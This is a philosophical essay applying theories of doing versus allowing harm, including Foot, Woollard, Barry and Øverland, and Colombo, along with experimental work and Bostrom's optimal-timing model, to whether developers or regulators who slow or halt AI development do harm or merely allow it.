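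On Liu's rule, someone who removes a barrier, or prevents one from being created, does harm if the barrier needs no further effort from them and they have no authority to withdraw it. The rule seems to cover both closing a service and banning training, unless the regulator's legal power counts as authority. It probably doesn't, since Liu has in mind a person's say over their own life, body and property. But Liu justifies the rule by arguing that doing harm interferes unjustly with what the victim controls. A hospital doesn't control a model still in training, so Liu's reasoning supports a milder verdict on the ban than the rule's wording does.

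### Enabling as a third category

Barry and Øverland ask whether something an agent did contributed to the harm, and whether a complete causal process connects what she did to the harm. If both answers are yes, she does harm, and if both are no, she allows it. If only the first is yes, she *enables* harm. Unlike Foot, they do not count enabling as a way of allowing harm.

Their case *Remove* is like *Rock*. Sue takes away a rock that would have stopped a cart, and the cart injures Bill. Her action contributed to the injury, but no causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill, so she enables the harm. If the rock had been holding the cart still at the top of the hill, removing it would have released the energy that carried the cart down, and Sue would have done harm.

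On their account, an agent must also accept greater costs to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater costs to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it. Woollard explains that this ranking rests on the idea of "giving rise to cost", which happens when somebody's location, movements or agency results in harm to another person. Those who do harm and those who enable it both normally give rise to cost, but those who do harm have more control over whether this happens.

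The ranking also applies to what people owe afterwards. Someone who has enabled harm must do more than a bystander to protect the people in danger, though less than if she had done harm. A regulator who closed a scanning service would therefore owe the hospitals more help against the rival's model than other officials would. She might, for example, have to pay someone else to scan their software.

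Barry and Øverland think it "plainly impermissible" for someone to save his own limb by removing a rock if this lets a second cart kill another person. Halting a careful developer could also protect some people from one danger while exposing others to another. But the halt might prevent deaths rather than the loss of a limb, so their verdict doesn't carry over to AI. Woollard doesn't think removing the rock is plainly impermissible even in the original case.

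Her main objection is that barrier removals differ morally. If every removal were enabling, driving away your own car and driving away Victor's would both be enabling, yet taking Victor's car seems much harder to justify. Two other versions of the third category allow for this difference. Matthew Hanser calls the category "preventing people from being saved" and thinks it is no worse than allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent.

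Timothy Hall thinks the moral status of what he calls "denials of resources" depends largely on who has a right to the resource. He holds that the rules against doing harm come from personal rights that people have before any political institutions exist, but that the rules about denying resources don't. This may leave a legislature more freedom to decide who is entitled to the protection that AI systems provide.

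### The verdicts side by side

The table shows how each account applies to the careful developer and the hospitals, assuming that the danger comes from a rival's model, the protection would have stopped it, and the developer had promised the hospitals nothing.

| Account | Developer postpones training | Developer switches off its scanning service | Regulator bans training only | Regulator closes the scanning service |
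|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Allows harm | Does harm | Does harm | Does harm |
| Foot (as usually read), Rickless | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| McMahan | Allows harm | Allows harm | Unclear | Does harm |
| Woollard | Allows harm | Allows harm | Probably allows harm | Does harm |
| Liu | Allows harm | Allows harm | Does harm, unless the regulator has authority over the model | Does harm, unless the regulator has authority over the service |
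| Hanser | Allows harm | Prevents rescue, no worse than allowing | Prevents rescue, worse than allowing | Prevents rescue, worse than allowing |
| Hall | Allows harm | Denies its own resource | Denies a resource, if an unfinished model is one | Denies a resource that belongs to others |
| Barry and Øverland | Allows harm | Enables harm | Enables harm | Enables harm |

On every account, a developer that postpones training allows harm. Postponement is the most common form of self-restraint, and Anthropic's delay to its next model is an example. Only Quinn and Bennett hold that a developer does harm if it switches off a service that is already running.

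The accounts disagree more about one-sided restriction. Only Foot and Rickless treat a regulator's closure of a working service as merely allowing harm. Whether it is worse than the developer closing the same service depends on whether ownership or authority matters. Woollard, McMahan, Liu, Hanser and Hall think that one of these, or something similar, does matter, while the other accounts put both closures in the same category.

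The accounts differ most about a ban on training. Someone who says that a ban does harm must rely on Quinn's or Bennett's view, or on Liu's rule as worded, unless they can show that training the model was already a way of protecting particular people. McMahan's and Woollard's accounts would support the claim only in that case.

### How moral approval affects the classification

Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested how ordinary people classify such cases. They ran three online experiments, each with 240 American users of Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of eight short stories, so 30 people read each story.

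The stories adapted *Push*, *Stayback* and *Remove*, with John as the agent and Tom as the person injured by the cart. In a fourth, *Interpose*, John puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. Each story has one version in which John knows that Tom will be injured and could easily avoid it, and another in which he doesn't know and couldn't be expected to.

Participants in the first experiment judged whether John did harm or allowed it. When he knowingly removed the rock, 63 per cent said that he did harm, compared with 20 per cent when he was innocent. Moral status made less difference in *Push*, where the figures were 83 and 57 per cent, and hardly any in *Stayback*, where they were 10 and 7 per cent.

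The second experiment added "enabling harm" as an option. In the innocent version of *Remove*, 63 per cent chose it. In the guilty version, answers split almost evenly, as 37 per cent chose enabling, 33 per cent doing and 30 per cent allowing. In *Interpose*, a majority chose enabling in both versions, 53 per cent when John was guilty and 77 per cent when he was innocent.

Barry and colleagues conclude that enabling is a separate category. The results support this only moderately, because 53 per cent of participants also chose enabling for the innocent version of *Push*, in which John pushes the cart himself. Some may have used "enabling" as a gentler word for doing harm by accident. The rock also had no stated owner, so the experiments did not test Woollard's claim that ownership matters.

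The third experiment asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. When John was guilty, the average was 5.87 for *Remove*, close to the 6.17 for *Push* and well above the 4.27 for *Stayback*. When he was innocent, *Remove* averaged 2.50, close to the 2.63 for *Stayback* and far below the 4.87 for *Push*. Participants treated removing a barrier like doing harm when John was guilty and like allowing harm when he was innocent.

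Fiery Cushman, Joshua Knobe and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2008 that people are more likely to say that someone did harm, rather than allowed it, when they think the behaviour was morally bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they see this as part of a wider pattern in which moral judgements also affect what people call a cause or an intentional act. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about end-of-life decisions. The experiments by Barry and colleagues fit this pattern but can't isolate the effect of moral disapproval, because John's knowledge of the danger changed along with his guilt.

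People who already oppose slowing AI are therefore likely to describe a halt as doing harm, and supporters are likely to say it only allows harm. Either side argues in a circle if it then offers its description as a reason for its opinion. The risk is greatest for one-sided restriction, because moral status changed people's answers most when John removed a barrier. It should be smallest when a developer merely declines to train a model, since nearly everyone said John allowed harm in *Stayback*, whether or not they had reason to blame him.

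This is an inference from stories about carts, and a real regulator fits neither version of John. She knows that a halt may expose people to danger, but she also thinks that failing to halt would be very bad. People may disagree about which version she resembles more.

Supporters of a halt can test their classification by imagining that a minister closes the same scanning service to help a rival company. If they think the minister does harm to the hospitals, they should say the same of a regulator who closes it to prevent a catastrophe, though she may have a much better justification. Opponents can imagine a halt they would welcome, such as one that stops a company they consider reckless, and ask whether they would still say it does harm.

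## What makes a course of events the normal one

People classify the same conduct differently partly because they disagree about whether it is morally acceptable, and partly because they have different ideas of how things would normally have gone. Foot asks whether a harmful sequence would have stopped without the agent, and Woollard asks what people take for granted. Both questions require a baseline, the course of events that someone's conduct either changes or leaves alone.

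### Why accounts of doing and allowing need a baseline

Suppose you ask a neighbour to water your flowers while you are away, but she forgets and they die. They would have lived if she had watered them, but they would also have lived if the Queen of England had, and nobody thinks the Queen let them die. In *The Doing/Allowing Distinction* (2018), Colombo uses this example of Schaffer's to argue that we need to ask what we could normally expect of a person, as well as whether the harm would have happened if that person had behaved differently.

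The same difficulty arises when we separate causes from background conditions. A fire may need both a dropped cigarette and oxygen, but people blame the cigarette. Schaffer proposed that a causal claim always compares an event with its alternatives. When we ask why the flowers died, we compare the neighbour's forgetting to water them with her remembering, and we don't consider whether the Queen could have watered them. But he accepted that he had no full account of which alternatives count.

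Bennett hoped to do without a normal course of events by counting the ways a person could have behaved. Colombo objects with the case of a lifeguard who is at a party when a child drowns. We could say that the child drowned because the lifeguard didn't rescue her, or because the lifeguard was at a party, and Colombo thinks we need an idea of normal conduct to choose between these explanations. Bennett could answer that he always prefers the less informative fact, which is that the lifeguard didn't rescue the child. But his rule still implies that the Queen allowed the flowers to die, so it isn't enough on its own.

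### Imagining the world without the agent

One way to set a baseline is to imagine that the agent never existed. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined two princes. The elder inherits the throne, while the younger wastes his own share of the inheritance and comes to ask his brother to feed him. The new king turns him away, and he dies of hunger. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and lived. The test therefore implies that the new king killed his brother, though he seems only to have let him die.

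We could instead ask what would have happened if the agent had existed but been somewhere else. Howard-Snyder replies with the case of Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. On this test, Franz merely allowed the death, which is absurd.

In Alan Donagan's 1977 version, the agent is still present but doesn't exercise his agency. The normal course of events is what would have happened had he "abstained from intervening in the course of nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests we might imagine him asleep or in a trance at the moment in question. He allowed the harm if it would have happened anyway, and did it if not. This gives the right answer in simple cases, because a sleeping man neither pushes anyone's head under water nor pulls anyone out. It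 doesn't help with Franz, since Hans would still have stepped in.

In Bennett's counterexample, an alarm will go off if a man called Henry pushes a button. Pushing it takes a fairly specific movement, but Henry has a muscular spasm coming on that he can barely control, and it will jerk his hand onto the button if he lets it run its course. He holds his hand still, and the alarm stays silent. Had Henry been unable to exercise his agency, the spasm would have set the alarm off, so Donagan's test implies that he actively kept it silent. Yet he seems merely to have refrained from setting it off.

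The case shows that "the course of nature" is less clear than it sounds, because Henry's own body is part of nature. A defender could leave the spasm out of the baseline by arguing that Henry's hand is his to control. But then the baseline would depend on a view about what belongs to whom, as well as on what would have happened without his agency.

I'm not sure that everyone will share Bennett's verdict.

 

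Bennett suggests that when someone strains to keep still, and almost any movement would have prevented the result, people will see his stillness as something he does. The more effort Henry needs, the more natural it is to say that he kept the alarm quiet. Bennett's other objection to these tests is more damaging. Someone who could have prevented a death and chose not to is in a very different position from someone who had nothing to do with it, but the tests encourage the thought that letting nature take its course is like not being there, with nothing to answer for.

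### The disease experiment

Kamm also compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. On her view, people you let die lose only the life they would have had through your help at that time, while people you kill lose life they had independently of you. To apply this distinction, we have to know what they would have had without you.

*Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo 2018) describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky which suggests that a change of wording can alter people's answers. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72 per cent chose A, the certain option.

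The other group read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose C, although it is the same as A, and 78 per cent chose D.

Kahneman and Tversky explained the reversal by a shift in the reference point. Describing an outcome as 200 people saved suggests a reference point where everyone dies, so the survivors look like a gain. Describing it as 400 people dying suggests one where everyone lives, so the deaths look like a loss. People are more willing to take risks to avoid a loss than to increase a gain.

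The philosopher Tamara Horowitz argued that what people call doing harm is simply a loss from some baseline, and what they call allowing harm is a failure to gain from a different baseline. If so, the doctrine of doing and allowing reflects attitudes to risk and has no moral basis.

Kamm answered that losing and failing to gain describe where people end up, whereas doing and allowing describe how they got there. Colombo's thesis illustrates the point with apples. You lose an apple whether I roll it down a hill or fail to stop it from rolling away, but I do harm only in the first case. You fail to gain an apple whether I divert one that was rolling towards you or fail to send you one that was rolling past, but again I do harm only in the first case. This reply seems right. Loss often accompanies doing harm, but either can occur without the other.

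Kamm also holds that the correct baseline for the experiment is that everyone dies. The disease kills people, so an official who chooses any of the four programmes allows deaths rather than causing them, although the wording of Program C obscures this.

Colombo accepts that doing harm differs from imposing a loss, but does not accept that careful thought will remove the effect of wording. Colombo argues that Kamm can call every option a case of allowing only because she already defines doing harm as intruding on another person's body or possessions. The sceptics doubt that our judgements about cases are reliable enough to support any such definition, so she can't answer them by assuming one. Colombo's own explanation is that the wording changes how people classify the act, so that they see Program A as saving 200 people while allowing 400 to die, and Program C as killing 400.

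Kahneman and Tversky didn't discuss doing and allowing, so their results fit Colombo's explanation but don't test it. Colombo's objection to Kamm is a fair point about method, but Kamm's verdict in this case doesn't depend heavily on Kamm's own definition. On Foot's account too, the disease is the harmful sequence, and a programme that leaves 400 people to die of it allows their deaths.

It also helps that participants learn the baseline at the outset, which is that the disease is expected to kill 600 people. When people disagree about what would happen without the agent, they have no stated baseline to settle the question.

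### Three senses of normal

Besides removing the agent, one can find a baseline by asking what normally happens. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary people and lawyers look for causes among deliberate human acts and departures from the normal. Oxygen is usually a mere condition of a fire, but its presence could be the cause in a factory that takes special care to exclude it.

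"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what ought to happen, or how a thing is meant to work. Suppose an old alarm clock is set for seven but usually rings at twenty past because the mechanism sticks, and its owner has promised a sick flatmate to switch it off today. If it rings at seven and wakes the flatmate, it has worked as it was meant to, but this is neither what usually happens nor what ought to have happened.

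McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, combines these senses by treating the normal as what is "supposed to" happen, relative to some standard. Standards can come from morality, biology, the design of an object or a regular pattern of events. An unreliable alarm clock is still supposed to ring on time, and tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, even though most get eaten first. Standards can conflict. Lobsters are supposed to be on the sea floor by the standards of biology, but in the tank by those of a fish shop.

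McGrath uses this idea to explain why a man who promised to water Alice's plant caused its death by not watering it, while Carlos, a stranger in Australia who also didn't water it, did not cause its death. She rejects the suggestion that the difference lies in what we could reasonably expect. Suppose Larry, a habitual liar, promises to water the plant and then creates misleading evidence that Iris will do it. It is now reasonable to expect Iris, not Larry, to water the plant. Yet the plant died because of Larry's failure to water it, not Iris's.

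On McGrath's rule, an omission causes a harm if the omitted act would have prevented it and if, by at least one applicable standard, it would have been normal for such an act to do so. Larry's omission can therefore count as a cause because he broke a promise, even though he behaved as he usually does. But people who favour different standards can each point to a different omission as a cause, and the rule doesn't settle who is right.

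McGrath's rule doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it either. She holds that a bodyguard who fails to catch a stone flying at his client causes the injury but still only allows it. Someone can therefore accept that norms help determine which omissions are causes without accepting that they determine which ones do harm.

### How norms affect causal judgements

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe argued in *Cause and Norm* (2009) that all three senses of normal influence what people call a cause. In one example, a machine short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery and the red one isn't. When both touch it, people tend to say that the red wire caused the short circuit, although the black wire was just as necessary. Nobody has done anything wrong, so moral disapproval can't explain their answer.

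Colombo (2024), in *Doing, Allowing, Framing*, turns Hitchcock's work into an account of doing and allowing. Each fact in a story has a *default* value, which it takes if nothing unusual happens, and a *deviant* value, which calls for an explanation. Suppose that Alice poisons a man's drink and that his bodyguard, who has an antidote, doesn't give it to him. Let A be 1 if Alice poisons the drink, B be 1 if the bodyguard gives the antidote, and D be 1 if the man dies. Each is otherwise 0. Then

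D = A and not-B.

The man dies only if Alice poisons him and the bodyguard withholds the antidote, so his death depends on both of them. To tell their roles apart, we set one person's conduct to its default and leave the other's as it was. Alice's default is not to poison anyone. If she follows it, the man lives, so his death depends on her departure from the default, and she does harm. According to Colombo, the bodyguard's default is not to give an antidote, since people don't normally administer antidotes. If the bodyguard follows it, the man still dies. We have to bring in Alice to explain the death, so the bodyguard allows it.

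With the equation and everyone's actions held fixed, the verdict on the bodyguard depends entirely on the default. If we think that a bodyguard with an antidote would normally use it, the default value of B is 1. The man then lives when B takes its default value, so the bodyguard does harm.

Colombo accepts that people can reasonably choose different defaults. She concludes that "doing" and "allowing" are a rule of thumb that sums up several morally relevant features of a case. The rule is reliable in ordinary cases but can mislead when a case is unfamiliar, when its description leaves too much out, or when norms conflict. Her thesis goes further and holds that there is sometimes no fact about whether somebody did harm or allowed it.

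That seems too pessimistic about the bodyguard. On McGrath's account, we can say that he allowed the death and that his job makes this inexcusable. A duty to act can make a failure worse without turning it into doing harm. Even so, Foot thinks that the absent actor does harm by failing to turn up, and it is hard to explain why the actor's obligation should affect the classification when the bodyguard's doesn't.

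### The sense Woollard's examples need

Woollard's normal presuppositions are assumptions that people make, which suggests the first sense of "normal", what usually happens. That sense works for *Oxygen*, since the air in a house nearly always contains oxygen, but not for the actor. Suppose he is notorious for missing performances, and half the audience expects an understudy. If normal meant usual, his absence would no longer be surprising enough to count as a link in the sequence, and he would merely allow the evening to be spoiled. But he still seems to spoil it, because he agreed to appear.

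Woollard's remark that "the default is that our property that we are using remains untouched by others" also needs the second sense, what ought to happen. In most places, people do usually leave others' property alone. But suppose Victor lives on a street where thieves take a car every night. If Bob took Victor's car, that would be quite usual, but he would still be doing harm to Victor. So the default has to be that other people *may not* touch Victor's car, whether or not they often do.

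The third sense, how a thing is meant to work, doesn't help here. A car is meant to carry people, not stop boulders, but it protects Victor just as well.

If normal means what ought to happen, we risk arguing in a circle, calling Bob's act harm because it was wrong and wrong because it was harm. Woollard can avoid the circle if the "ought" covers only what people are entitled to, rather than what is right all things considered. Suppose Bob takes Victor's car because it is the only way to save a thousand people. He does harm because Victor was entitled to keep the car, and we can still ask whether saving the thousand justifies it. But the classification depends on a moral view about who is entitled to what, so someone who thinks Victor stole the car will classify the case differently.

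### Routine thefts and routine bombs

Blair shows a problem with taking "normal" to mean only what usually happens. In *Brake Cable*, a case from Woollard's book, a woman fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car. A thief steals it, can't stop on a steep hill, and dies. The woman seems to have done harm, and Woollard's test can explain this because people assume that cars have brakes. Blair then imagines a neighbourhood where thieves often steal cars and owners often remove brake cables. The thieves know this and think the risk worth taking. There, the missing cable no longer violates anyone's assumptions, so the woman seems merely to allow the death.

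Blair's other case is a war zone where armies have for years used a type of bomb that sucks the oxygen out of the surrounding air. If someone sets one off and people suffocate, the lack of oxygen that kills them is no longer surprising. The test therefore implies that the bomber merely allows them to die. Blair thinks the bomber does harm whatever anyone has come to expect, and he is surely right.

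Woollard might reply that we should look beyond the war zone, since air contains oxygen nearly everywhere. This gets the right answer here, but most inhabited places also have drinking water, and that doesn't make a lack of water in the desert abnormal. Without a rule for how widely to look, we would just be picking whichever area gives the verdict we already wanted.

A better reply is that the people in the war zone were using the air, so, like the air in Jones's house, it counted as theirs no matter how often bombs remove it. The bomber does harm for the same reason Bob does when he takes Victor's car on a street full of thieves.

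This reply doesn't work for *Brake Cable*, because the thief had no claim to the woman's cable. One could say, using the third sense of normal, that a car is meant to have brakes even if many cars on the street lack them. That explains why the missing cable is still abnormal, but the explanation may also apply where it shouldn't. Suppose the cable had worn out and the owner never replaced it. Cars are meant to be in good repair, so perhaps her failure to replace it is abnormal too, and she does harm to whoever steals the car. A defender would have to say that a car is meant to have brakes but that nobody expects owners to repair cars they aren't driving.

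Woollard's amendment for guns offers a simpler answer. The danger came from the woman's own car, so she did more than withdraw protection against a danger from elsewhere. This stretches the amendment a little, since the catch in a gun helps to supply the force behind the bullet, whereas a brake cable does nothing to move a car. The thief's own choice also matters more in Blair's version than in the original, because a man who drives off in a car that he knows may have no brakes accepts a risk that an unsuspecting thief doesn't. Anyone who feels less sure that the woman killed him may be responding to that choice, and not to how common the practice has become.

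Habit matters more to McGrath's rule than to Woollard's test. In one of McGrath's cases, Alan hikes into a forest every week to water a plant he likes. One week he forgets, and it dies. The plant isn't his and he promised nobody anything, but McGrath thinks his regular visits set a standard, so his failure to water the plant caused its death. The man whose bank account fed a village also set a regular pattern, but on Woollard's view that pattern gave the villagers no claim to the money.

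## Whether slowing AI departs from the normal course of events

AI companies have released more capable models year after year, so a slowdown looks like an interruption. Anyone who treats rapid progress as the normal course of events will say that a pause deprives people of things they would otherwise have had, such as a cure. But we can also take the world before a new system exists as the baseline. Training the system is then the intervention, and a company that doesn't train it leaves people as they were.

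### Surgery on a dying patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He writes that "the baseline is not safe" and compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will kill him within months. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many such deaths.

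His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

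(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. In a simple version of Bostrom's model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If that work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, the formula gives a risk of about 19 per cent. People who faced a 50 per cent risk today should then wait about nine years, and people who faced a 20 per cent risk should wait about eight months.

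Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. In his fuller models, the best plan is therefore often "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building such a system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before launching it. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

We can't use these calculations to determine whether a delay does harm or allows it, because they count a death from heart disease the same as a death caused by AI. Bostrom's comparison with surgery is more helpful, because a surgeon who decides not to operate lets the disease take its course, whereas one who cuts an artery by mistake kills the patient. In this analogy, disease is the harmful sequence already under way and superintelligence is the intervention. Although Bostrom argues against long delays, his analogy fits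 the second baseline better than the first.

He also uses the word "default" in a second sense. He measures the length of a delay from the date the launch would have happened if nobody had hurried or paused, so this default includes all the ordinary work of building the system. The two uses are consistent, since he isn't trying to classify the delay, but readers could take either baseline from his paper.

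Life would also change without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if anti-aging treatments arrived some other way, people could reasonably wait much longer for AI to become safe. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom replied to a similar point that progress on longevity has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. A pause that left existing models in use would still allow that help.

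### The patient's consent

Jan Kulveit objected in the same discussion that Bostrom's analogy leaves out the patient's preferences, as if a social planner could decide when to operate. Bostrom answered that he was working out what follows if only the interests of existing people count. He would not argue that this view is correct or claim to endorse it all things considered.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, makes consent central to his case for caution. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he argues that nobody should build superintelligence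 without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimous consent because that would amount to a ban.

The taxi case makes it look as if little is lost by waiting, which Bostrom would dispute. Suppose instead that one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the canal. The passenger might now die if the driver waits, so the choice is much harder. This urgency makes the jump easier to justify, but the driver would still be allowing a death if he waited and the passenger died, and killing the other passengers if he jumped and the car fell into the water.

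This also explains why consent matters so much to Häggström. A surgeon needs permission to cut into somebody's body, but not to leave a stranger alone. Some people might gladly consent to an early launch. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have less to lose from one, and it would be wrong to treat their wishes as unimportant. But unlike a heart patient, they can't accept the risk only for themselves.

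### Whether a delayed cure is a harm

Other readers of Bostrom's paper argued online about whether a delay harms the people it leaves without a cure. One said that someone who stopped a cancer cure from arriving in time would have harmed the patient, who would die whether or not we called the cure a "forgone benefit". Another answered that a patient can sue a factory whose chemicals gave him cancer, but can't sue a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure, or the agency that refused her a grant.

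The first reader thought force made the difference. A gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient, and a government that forbids companies to work on medical breakthroughs does much the same. The second reader replied that a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient, though nobody forced him to leave, and that forcing a scientist to retire harms her but not the people her discoveries might have cured.

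The second reader seems right that force isn't what matters. In both surgical cases, the surgeon has already taken on the patient, so the patient has a claim to the surgeon's help that rests on more than need. On Woollard's account, the gunman resembles Bob when Bob blocks the road to stop a neighbour from bringing the car he had agreed to park above Victor. Someone with cancer normally has no such claim to research that a company might do. The second reader allowed an exception for research the public has already paid for. A regulator who shut down a trial in which patients were receiving a promising drug would also be much closer to the gunman.

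Lawsuits are rather weak evidence for any of this, because courts have practical reasons for refusing claims against scientists and governments. The first reader, who supported faster AI development, said that being unable to sue was beside the point, since the deaths would matter just as much. They would, but we can agree that a death from cancer is a terrible harm and still ask whether the regulator or the disease did that harm.

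The second reader mainly objected to the wording. Saying that regulation "would likely cause grave harm" puts an extra burden on its supporters, because people demand more justification for a policy that causes harm than for one that fails to prevent it. One could instead say, as Bostrom usually does, that regulation has a cost in lives, but the reader thought that even this made the speaker's preferred policy the default for measuring costs.

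The complaint about "harm" is fair if the speaker hasn't shown that regulation does the harm. It is less convincing about "cost". We can find that more people die of cancer under one policy than another without assuming that either is normal. Someone who starts from the slower policy will describe the same difference as a gain from speeding up, much as Kahneman and Tversky varied the wording in their disease experiment.

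### Default policies and normal courses

Supporters of delay sometimes argue that caution should be the default because nobody knows what goals advanced AI systems will have. A defender of faster development answered online that this ignorance supports acceleration just as well, since AI systems might have better values than people do and delaying them could entrench worse ones. The writer also argued that a society should not commit to a pause when the odds seem to favour it by only 51 to 49, and preferred to rely on effects that are easier to estimate, especially those on people alive now. Matthew Barnett defends acceleration on similar grounds in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He expects it to bring billions of living people faster medical progress and much greater prosperity.

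If our ignorance really were symmetrical, it would give us no reason to hurry either. But it may not be, since people can usually end a mistaken delay, whereas they can't undo an extinction. On the other hand, people who die during the delay can't come back, and Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

That argument concerns which policy to adopt when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas the normal course of events is what would happen without the conduct we are judging. A hospital may reasonably have a default policy of removing any lump that could be cancerous, but the surgeon who removes one is still intervening, and if she cuts an artery, she does the harm. So even if acceleration were the right default policy, a pause would not automatically count as doing harm. Supporters of delay face the same problem, because choosing caution as a policy doesn't show that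 the cautious world is the normal one.

### Testing both baselines

"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what people are entitled to, or how something is meant to work. The two baselines are more plausible in some of these senses than in others.

Rapid progress in AI is usual. AI systems kept improving quickly through 2026, and by late November Anthropic said that AI was dramatically speeding up its own research. A year without a more capable model from any company would surprise people who follow the industry. But this is a trend in models, and nobody can work out from their test scores when a particular cancer will become curable. It is still usual for people with incurable cancers to die of them.

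The trend also consists largely of decisions by the companies whose conduct we are judging. The normal course of events depends on who is deciding, because we find it by leaving out that agent's own conduct. If we leave out a company's conduct, nobody trains the model, so a company that slows itself doesn't interrupt anything in this sense. If we leave out a regulator's order, the company trains the model as planned, so a regulator who halts the training does interrupt the normal course of events.

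Donagan's test is based on what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. By that test, the regulator would be doing harm to anyone the model would have saved. Foot and Woollard don't draw this conclusion, because a person can change the course of events and still only allow harm, as the man who kicks away the rock does.

The second sense of normal favours the second baseline, at least for dangerous systems. People are entitled not to have others endanger their bodies without good reason, and some developers have promised to slow down in certain circumstances. No developer has promised the public a cure by a certain date. Barnett argues that faster progress would benefit people, but even a very large benefit doesn't entitle them to it. A developer that waits until its safeguards are adequate therefore gives people what it owes them. If the system were harmless, such as a program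 that could only predict the shapes of proteins, nobody would be entitled either to have it or to be without it.

The third sense depends on how institutions treat new products, which varies. In most countries, a company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Patients sometimes die while they wait, and critics accuse regulators of being too slow, but few people would say that a regulator still reading the evidence had killed them. A company that makes kettles or phone apps can usually sell them without prior approval, and the government steps in if they turn out to be dangerous. Some opponents of a pause appeal to this second pattern, arguing that since governments don't halt most new technologies, the people who want to halt AI must prove their case.

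Current American and European law treats the most capable AI models more like kettles than medicines. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European codes of practice require disclosure, but developers don't need a regulator's approval to train or release a model. The law is therefore meant to let development go ahead unless somebody has grounds to stop it, which supports the first baseline. Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait would move AI a little closer to medicines.

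But it would be strange if such a law decided who had done harm. Suppose a regulator halts work on a model that would have helped to cure a patient. The next day the legislature passes a licensing law, and the day after that another regulator refuses a licence for a model that would have helped to cure a second patient. Both patients die. If the third sense settled the question, the first regulator might have done harm and the second merely allowed it, although they left their patients in the same position. Woollard's test avoids this result as long as neither patient had a claim to the cure or could take it for granted.

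### Where normality matters in Woollard's test

Normality matters less in Woollard's test than the argument about baselines suggests. A fact is substantial if it is positive *or* contrary to normal presuppositions, so it can meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| | Agrees with normal presuppositions | Contrary to normal presuppositions |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive fact** | Substantial | Substantial |
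| **Negative fact** | Non-substantial, unless the victim had the right kind of claim | Substantial |

The top row is the same in both columns, so a positive fact can be a link in a harmful sequence whether or not it is normal. Suppose a company launches a group of AI agents, the agents send commands to a chemical plant, the commands open a valve, and the escaping gas kills people nearby. Each of these facts is positive. If every AI company launched agents every morning, the launch would be normal, but the company would still have done harm. Similarly, pushing an occupied car towards a cliff would do harm even if people did it routinely.

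The fact that AI development is normal does not turn harm that an AI system does into harm merely allowed. It may still affect how much we blame the developer, since one that took all the usual precautions is probably less culpable than one that took none. But that is a judgement about the developer, not about the sequence of events that led to the harm.

Restraint is different because it leads to harm through things that don't happen. A company doesn't train a model, nobody finds the cure, and the patient doesn't receive it. These are negative facts, so they can be links in the sequence leading to the harm only if they are contrary to normal presuppositions or if the patient had the right kind of claim. If a regulator ordered the restraint, that order is a positive fact, but it affects the patient only because the cure is missing.

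The claim that a slowdown does harm therefore depends on rapid progress being so normal that patients can take a future cure for granted. People can claim that a company does harm when its system kills someone without assuming that the world without AI is normal at all.

Patients probably do not take future cures for granted. If a minister cut off a country's supply of antibiotics, people would lose something that everyone assumes modern medicine will provide. A patient whose doctor has just told her that her cancer is incurable does not assume in the same way that someone will discover a drug to cure it. She may hope for one, and she may have read that AI companies expect to find it. If AI began to produce cures every month, she could reasonably expect one, but she still would not take it for granted as she does the air in her bedroom.

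One objection is that the difference depends on how we word it. Instead of saying that the company didn't train the model, we could say that its computers stood idle or ran another program, and those facts sound positive. But they matter to the patient only because the cure is missing. They are like the positive facts in Blair's case of the cancelled payment.

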